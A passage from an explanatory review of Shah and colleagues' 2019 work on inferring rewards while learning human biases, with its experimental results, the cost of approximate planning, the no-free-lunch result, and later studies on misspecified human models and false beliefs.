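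On the other demonstrators, knowing some of the rewards helped little. Each algorithm won on six of the twelve demonstrators, and without the two noisy discounters Algorithm 2 would have led 88.4 to 87.7. Shah told Filan that he had expected Algorithm 1 to do quite a bit better, because known rewards give it a reliable signal about the biases. The paper attributes the result to Algorithm 2 starting near an optimal planner, which is a good starting point for most of these demonstrators. Algorithm 1 could start there too, but the team did not report a version that did.

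Algorithm 1 did worst on the overconfident walkers with noise, and nearly worst on them without it, losing to the better baseline by about 5 points. This is odd, because overconfidence should be one of the easier biases for a VIN to represent. The chance of slipping was the same in every grid, so the network only had to learn a fixed set of wrong transition weights. When Filan asked which biases the networks could express, Shah first said they could definitely express this one, then wondered whether they had enough layers to do it exactly. He thought they could generally get very close to the simulated biases without matching them.

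Algorithm 1 did better with noisy demonstrators (92.5) than with consistent ones (86.6). This may be because noise can be informative when the observer sees the complete policy. If a Boltzmann walker splits 73–27 between two steps, the observer can infer that their Q-values differ by 1, whereas a walker who always takes the best step reveals only which step is best. A planner that has learned how the noise works can use the size of that difference.

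### What the approximate planner cost

The abstract describes the benefit of learning biases as "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact planner. To measure that loss, the team needed an exact planner they could compute gradients through. Ordinary value iteration was unsuitable because it takes a maximum at each step, so they replaced the maximum with log-sum-exp, a smooth function that stays close to the larger of two numbers when they are far apart. For 10 and 5, it gives log(e¹⁰ + e⁵) ≈ 10.007. They then inferred rewards by running gradients back through this "soft" value iteration.

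On the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1 and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9. The paper's text gives 86.2 for Algorithm 2, but in its appendix that score belongs to a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. The version that trains both jointly, which the paper defines as Algorithm 2, scored 88.5. The fairest comparison for the exact planner is the optimal baseline, which scored 87.3, because both correctly assume that the demonstrator is optimal. Using a network instead of the exact planner therefore lowers the score by about 11 points.

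"Dwarfed" is fair for the noise-free demonstrators. The exact planner beat every other method on all six and averaged 9 points more than the optimal baseline, while learning gained less than half a point over that baseline. The exact planner did best even on the biased agents, which it wrongly assumed to be optimal, so exact planning with a slightly wrong model worked better than approximate planning with a flexible one.

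The results for noisy demonstrators don't support the claim. The exact planner averaged 48 on them, about the same as the VIN that assumed optimality, because precise planning cannot make up for a model that doesn't allow for random mistakes. The exact planner's overall average of 71.9 was below those of both learning algorithms and the Boltzmann baseline.

The team did not compare Algorithm 1 with an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. Shah's remark to Filan suggests that he expected such a planner to beat the Boltzmann VIN, and it probably would. But percent reward cannot exceed 100, and Algorithm 1 averaged 92.5 on the noisy walkers, so an exact Boltzmann planner could beat it there by at most 7.5 points, about as much as Algorithm 1 gained over the Boltzmann VIN. On the noisy hyperbolic discounters, the exact planner could beat Algorithm 1 by at most 1.5 points. For noisy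 demonstrators, the loss from approximation might cancel the benefit of learning, but it could not be much larger than that benefit.

Schwarzer and colleagues later showed that a neural network can avoid much of this loss of accuracy without planning. They trained an image-processing network to take a demonstrator's policy as input and output the reward map directly. They used the same number of tasks as Algorithm 1, with 5,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Over 30 trials, the network scored close to the maximum for all twelve types of demonstrator and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on each. They conjecture that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy because it has to approximate the demonstrator with a VIN and then work backwards through the VIN to infer the reward.

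The policies must therefore have contained enough information to find the best squares, and Algorithm 1 failed to extract some of it. But the direct network may have had another advantage, because it trained on thousands of reward maps from the same generator and could learn that a typical map has seven rewarded squares and zeros everywhere else. Shah and colleagues let their algorithms infer any value for any square. The direct network also needs known rewards, so it cannot replace Algorithm 2.

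### Good predictions from worthless rewards

Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without its initial training on optimal walkers. This leaves only Assumption 1, which is not enough to get around the no-free-lunch result. Joint training then averaged 2.6% of the maximum reward, down from 86.4% with the initial training, and the alternating version averaged −3.9%, down from 85.0%.

These near-zero scores suggest that the learned rewards were arbitrary, since the sign flip would have produced large negative scores. A mixture of correct and reversed runs could also average to zero, but the results would then vary widely between runs, and the paper gives a margin of only 3.7 points for joint training on each demonstrator.

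The appendix reports a second measure, which shows what the algorithm was doing. The team kept the inferred rewards, moved the walls, and checked how often each planner, using its inferred rewards, predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the optimal demonstrator, the two measures rank the methods very differently.

| Method | Percent reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1 | 25.7% |
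| Algorithm 2 | 88.5 | 63.6% |
| Assume optimal | 87.3 | 61.3% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9 | 62.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6 | 72.4% |

The version with worthless rewards predicted behaviour best for all twelve demonstrators. With nothing to keep the planner close to optimal, training found a planner and a set of rewards that together fitted the behaviour well, although the rewards were useless with any other planner. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that such pairs always exist, and this experiment showed that ordinary gradient descent can find one.

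This result is harder to interpret because the paper reports exactly the same score, 2.6 ± 3.7, for joint training without the optimal start on all twelve demonstrators. Demonstrators as different as a myopic one and a noisy optimal one should have led to at least slightly different rewards. Perhaps the rewards barely moved from their random starting values and only the planner adapted to the demonstrations, or perhaps there is an error in the code or the table. The paper does not comment on the repeated score. The alternating version's scores do vary between demonstrators, from −8.7 to −0.8, and that version also predicted behaviour about as well as the full Algorithm 2, so the main finding does not depend on the repeated score.

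The exact planner, by contrast, has the best rewards and the worst predictions. Its accuracy of 25.7% is little better than guessing among five actions. The paper notes that high accuracy is difficult because a square often has several equally good actions. All the methods faced these ties, but a trained network may be able to learn which of the tied actions a simulated walker tends to take, while an exact planner cannot. Learning this would improve the network's predictions but would not help it work out what the walker wants.

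Among the methods that used a trained network and a sensible starting point, accuracy hardly varied even when the share of reward they recovered differed greatly. On the noisy optimal walker, the Boltzmann baseline predicted 60.5% of actions and recovered 90.7% of the reward, while the optimal baseline predicted 56.7% of actions and recovered 8.5% of the reward. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures might consider either model acceptable.

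## The limits the authors state, and later evidence on them

Shah and colleagues tested their algorithms on simple simulated tasks instead of real people, which they called a core limitation. They also called it a very strong assumption that a person has the same bias across many tasks, and they thought the approach would need better differentiable planners to be practical. Later research is relevant to all three limits. It also examines how much harm a wrong model of the person does and what happens when a mistake comes from a false belief about the world.

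### Real people

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explained why recruiting volunteers does not easily solve the first problem. The experimenters would have to use each volunteer's behaviour or statements to infer what the volunteer wants. If they misjudged how biases affected that evidence, they would score the algorithm against the wrong answer.

One way around this is to tell people which reward function to pursue. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this with seven people on a 10×10 grid of coloured tiles. They used five reward functions, each giving a value to each of four colours. Under each function, every participant steered through the grid five times and chose the better of two routes five times. The team made the steering slippery so that it would be harder than comparing routes.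 They assumed that people were Boltzmann rational, but estimated the rationality parameter β from a person's behaviour under four of the reward functions before inferring the fifth.

This resembles Algorithm 1, but the "planner" it learns from the known rewards has only one adjustable number, β. Over 35 trials, the fitted β gave better inferences from steering than the usual default of β = 1, and no worse inferences from route comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm could choose which kind of evidence to request.

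The study had only seven participants, and much of their trouble probably came from the slippery controls. It supports measuring how error-prone someone is more than it supports learning their biases. The team's simulations are more informative about bias. In these, the team measured regret on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than acting at random. For a simulated walker that was both myopic and too focused on the most intense rewards, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of the biases. The last two are too close to separate, given margins of about 0.1.

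Fitting β did not help with an optimistic walker, which overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The best β for this walker varied with the reward function, so a value measured on known tasks did not carry over to new ones.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If someone makes a choice whose reward is 2 lower than the best option's, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most e^(−2β), which is 14% for β = 1 but only about 0.005% for β = 5. A machine that overestimates β can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one such choice, while one that underestimates β only stays unsure for longer. The same effect would explain why assuming optimality failed so badly on the noisy walkers in 2019.

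### One planner for every task

Shah and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that people plan in the same way across variations of one task, but they expected biases to differ between tasks because people have rules of thumb for particular domains. Even a small change in the task may matter. In the coloured grid, the same volunteers judged routes almost perfectly but steered much less reliably, although the rewards and the kind of grid were the same.

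People also get better with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied this case mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. One of their examples is a film service whose user is still learning which films they like.

They first considered a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. A machine that recommends whatever the learner chose last will soon be recommending nearly the best option, but it may never learn how much the learner values the other options. Suppose the viewer watches only thrillers. They may dislike all other films, or they may like every film equally and have no reason to switch. The viewing record is the same in both cases, so any estimate of their preferences must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the record gets. If the service loses its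 thrillers, the machine has no basis for suggesting anything else.

The machine can learn more if the learner is Boltzmann rational about its current estimates and these estimates approach the truth. It can then also use how often the learner picks the less popular options. With β = 1, a viewer who picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10% values thrillers above comedies by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and comedies above documentaries by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the learner's total error over T choices grows like √T, the total error of a machine that makes estimates this way grows at most slightly faster, like √(T log T), so its average error per choice tends to zero.

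This proof allows behaviour to change over time, but the learner must end up knowing exactly what each option is worth. It does not cover someone who remains biased after years of practice, and the authors leave that case to future work.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated unfinished learning by stopping the training of artificial pilots at various points in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. An observer that assumed the pilot was near-optimal then had to infer where the pad was. The observer's error increased gradually as the gap between the real and assumed pilots grew.

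### Ways around the approximate planner

The 2019 algorithms can use any differentiable planner, so Shah and colleagues expected them to improve as planners did. Several later teams avoided differentiable planners. Chan and colleagues noted that the 2019 team had attributed the limited benefit of learning biases to its neural network, and gave their own algorithm a perfect model of each bias to see how large the benefit could be. Ghosal and colleagues also planned exactly and compared about 1,000 candidate reward functions, which is feasible when a reward function consists of four colour values. In the 2019 grids, each of at least 98 open squares could have any value, so no list of candidates could cover the possibilities.

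Larger tasks still require approximation, but some methods approximate without running a planner backwards. Schwarzer and colleagues' network, for example, maps behaviour directly to rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) train one network to estimate rewards and another to estimate the value of each state. They add a penalty whenever a state's estimated value is lower than what some action there would earn. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) take a policy already trained to drive well and imitate an inattentive driver by hiding some of the cars from it. These methods solve different problems from the 2019 paper's, so their results don't show how well the original algorithms would do with a better planner.

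### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, mostly by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. In one set of tests, the demonstrator moved among ten states and the observer had to infer which of 64 possible reward functions was the true one. The score was the log loss, −ln p, where p is the observer's final probability for the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that assigns equal probability to all 64 reward functions scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16. Observers with the right model of the bias did far better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. Some observers that assumed Boltzmann rationality did worse than they would have by ignoring the behaviour and keeping their initial beliefs.

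For example, a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger than the near one.

The damage looks much greater than in the 2019 experiments, partly because the scores measure different things. Percent reward stays high despite almost any error as long as the observer identifies the best square, while log loss gets much worse when the observer is confident in a wrong answer. The fixed β may also have contributed, since Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a lower, fitted value would have avoided some of the damage.

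Designers may not need an exact model of a bias. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann observer. So did one who confused two forms of myopia, a short planning horizon and a steep discount on later rewards.

Biases can even make it easier to infer what people want. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward function. An observer with the correct model gained only 0.3% of the information needed to identify the reward function. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the observer gained 50%, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. An observer needs a good model of the bias to benefit from it.

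Nobody has a perfect model of a person, and Hong and colleagues showed that even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They proved that for any task with continuous actions, any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

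The proof relies on a contrived demonstrator. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the observer has recorded a single action, 0.7. The demonstrator could be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action extremely close to 0.7, but only if their true reward function is unusual. If the interval around 0.7 is narrow enough, this difference from the model barely changes their overall behaviour, but it completely changes what the recorded action implies about the reward.

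Hong and colleagues also found a condition that rules out such cases:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's choices perfectly. The constant c describes how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward parameters change, and the bound requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never make a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. The authors give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

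Under this condition, halving the divergence halves the bound, but the bound can be very loose. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the divergence caused by misjudging someone's discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the formula allows a divergence of up to 100, whereas a model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

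The team also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team then trained a policy to imitate these players and inferred the reward using assumed models that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy itself. The closer the assumed model was to the human policy, the more accurate the inferred reward, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging evidence from human data, but it comes from an easy case. The only unknown in the reward was the position of the pad, a single number, and the intermediate models were blends that already included the policy learned from the players.

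Kim and colleagues assume only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, without modelling mistakes in detail. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The limits put a number on Assumption 2a, that the demonstrator is close to optimal. As in ordinary IRL, a constant reward function always passes. To avoid choosing it, the method picks the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline, such as random behaviour.

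They tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest. They measured error by how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred rewards. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error for maximum entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to infer high rewards for whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators ignored most of the portals.

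A similar test used a small language model and five arithmetic tools, and each demonstrator was competent in only one tool. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

In both tests, at least one demonstrator knew each portal or tool. But if everyone underestimates how long work takes, no demonstrator shows what good planning looks like. The method also has to be given the limits on each person's losses. When these are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. In the 2019 experiments, however, the rewards that came with the best predictions of behaviour were useless, so predictive accuracy would be a poor guide to setting the limits.

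### False beliefs

Filan pointed out to Shah that many familiar biases are errors about the world, whereas the 2019 paper assumes that the demonstrator has an accurate world model. Shah answered that planning errors were the kind he had some idea how to handle. He added that a planner could in principle take in the true world model, distort it and plan with the result.

This covers only some false beliefs. It works for a fixed error, such as always underestimating the risk of slipping, but not for walking to a café that has already closed, because that mistake depends on what the person has seen. The paper suggests future work on inferring beliefs.

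Banerjee and colleagues model one common source of false beliefs, which is failing to notice things. Their simulated driver plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed, and chooses which ones to consider as follows:

P(set of objects) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects + bias)

The bias term adds a weight for each object, and each type of object has its own weight. A negative weight for ice describes a driver who tends to overlook it. The team simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover each driver's three weights from 125 trips. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. If overlooking a car would cause a crash with a penalty of 100, noticing it is worth 99 after subtracting 1 for the effort of attention. A bias of −20 reduces this to 79 and a bias of −50 to 49, but with either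 bias the driver notices the car almost every time, so the bias is hard to estimate from the trips.

The team then tested whether standard IRL could explain such behaviour as a preference. They fitted it to 100 trips by a driver who overlooked ice, allowing a bonus for driving on ice and adjustments to the noise and the discount factor. It could not reproduce the trips. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A driver who enjoys ice still expects to skid, unlike one who hasn't noticed it. In cases like this, a developer can tell from the poor predictions that the model is wrong.

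The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, from about 12 minutes of driving each. But in all these tests the reward function was already known, so they cover only the first half of Algorithm 1, which learns the bias. Banerjee and colleagues say that testing on human behaviour is an important next step.

### Shah's later views

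When the paper appeared in 2019, more than a year after Shah had done the work, he had lost much of his optimism about its original purpose. He no longer expected anyone to learn all human values and then have a machine optimise them. He preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning. For the near term, he thought modelling specific biases would probably work better than learning them from scratch. Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct bias model is often good enough supports this view.

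He also expected algorithms to do better with more information, such as demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Later evidence is less favourable. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which a ranking-based method's error stays fixed while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

In the 2020 interview, Shah told Filan he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. He had come to see Boltzmann rationality as a fairly reasonable model, since it gives every action some probability and better actions more. He still thought it would lead to wrong inferences when people make systematic mistakes. He now imagined an assistant that, if asked to design a city, would read about urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with the user. Inferring goals by watching people would be much less than a fifth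 of what it did.

Shah still expected the no-free-lunch result to matter only in theory, although he doubted that learning a planner was the way around it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that someone has to supply normative assumptions, meaning judgements about what counts as a mistake, because these cannot come from behaviour alone. The later studies are compatible with both views. Ghosal and colleagues told people what to pursue, Hong and colleagues assumed that the data pointed to a single reward function, and Kim and colleagues set a limit on each demonstrator's losses. Such assumptions were easy to make because the researchers had chosen the goals themselves. They are much harder to make about the person in Evans's example, who promises to clean the house and goes to a party instead.
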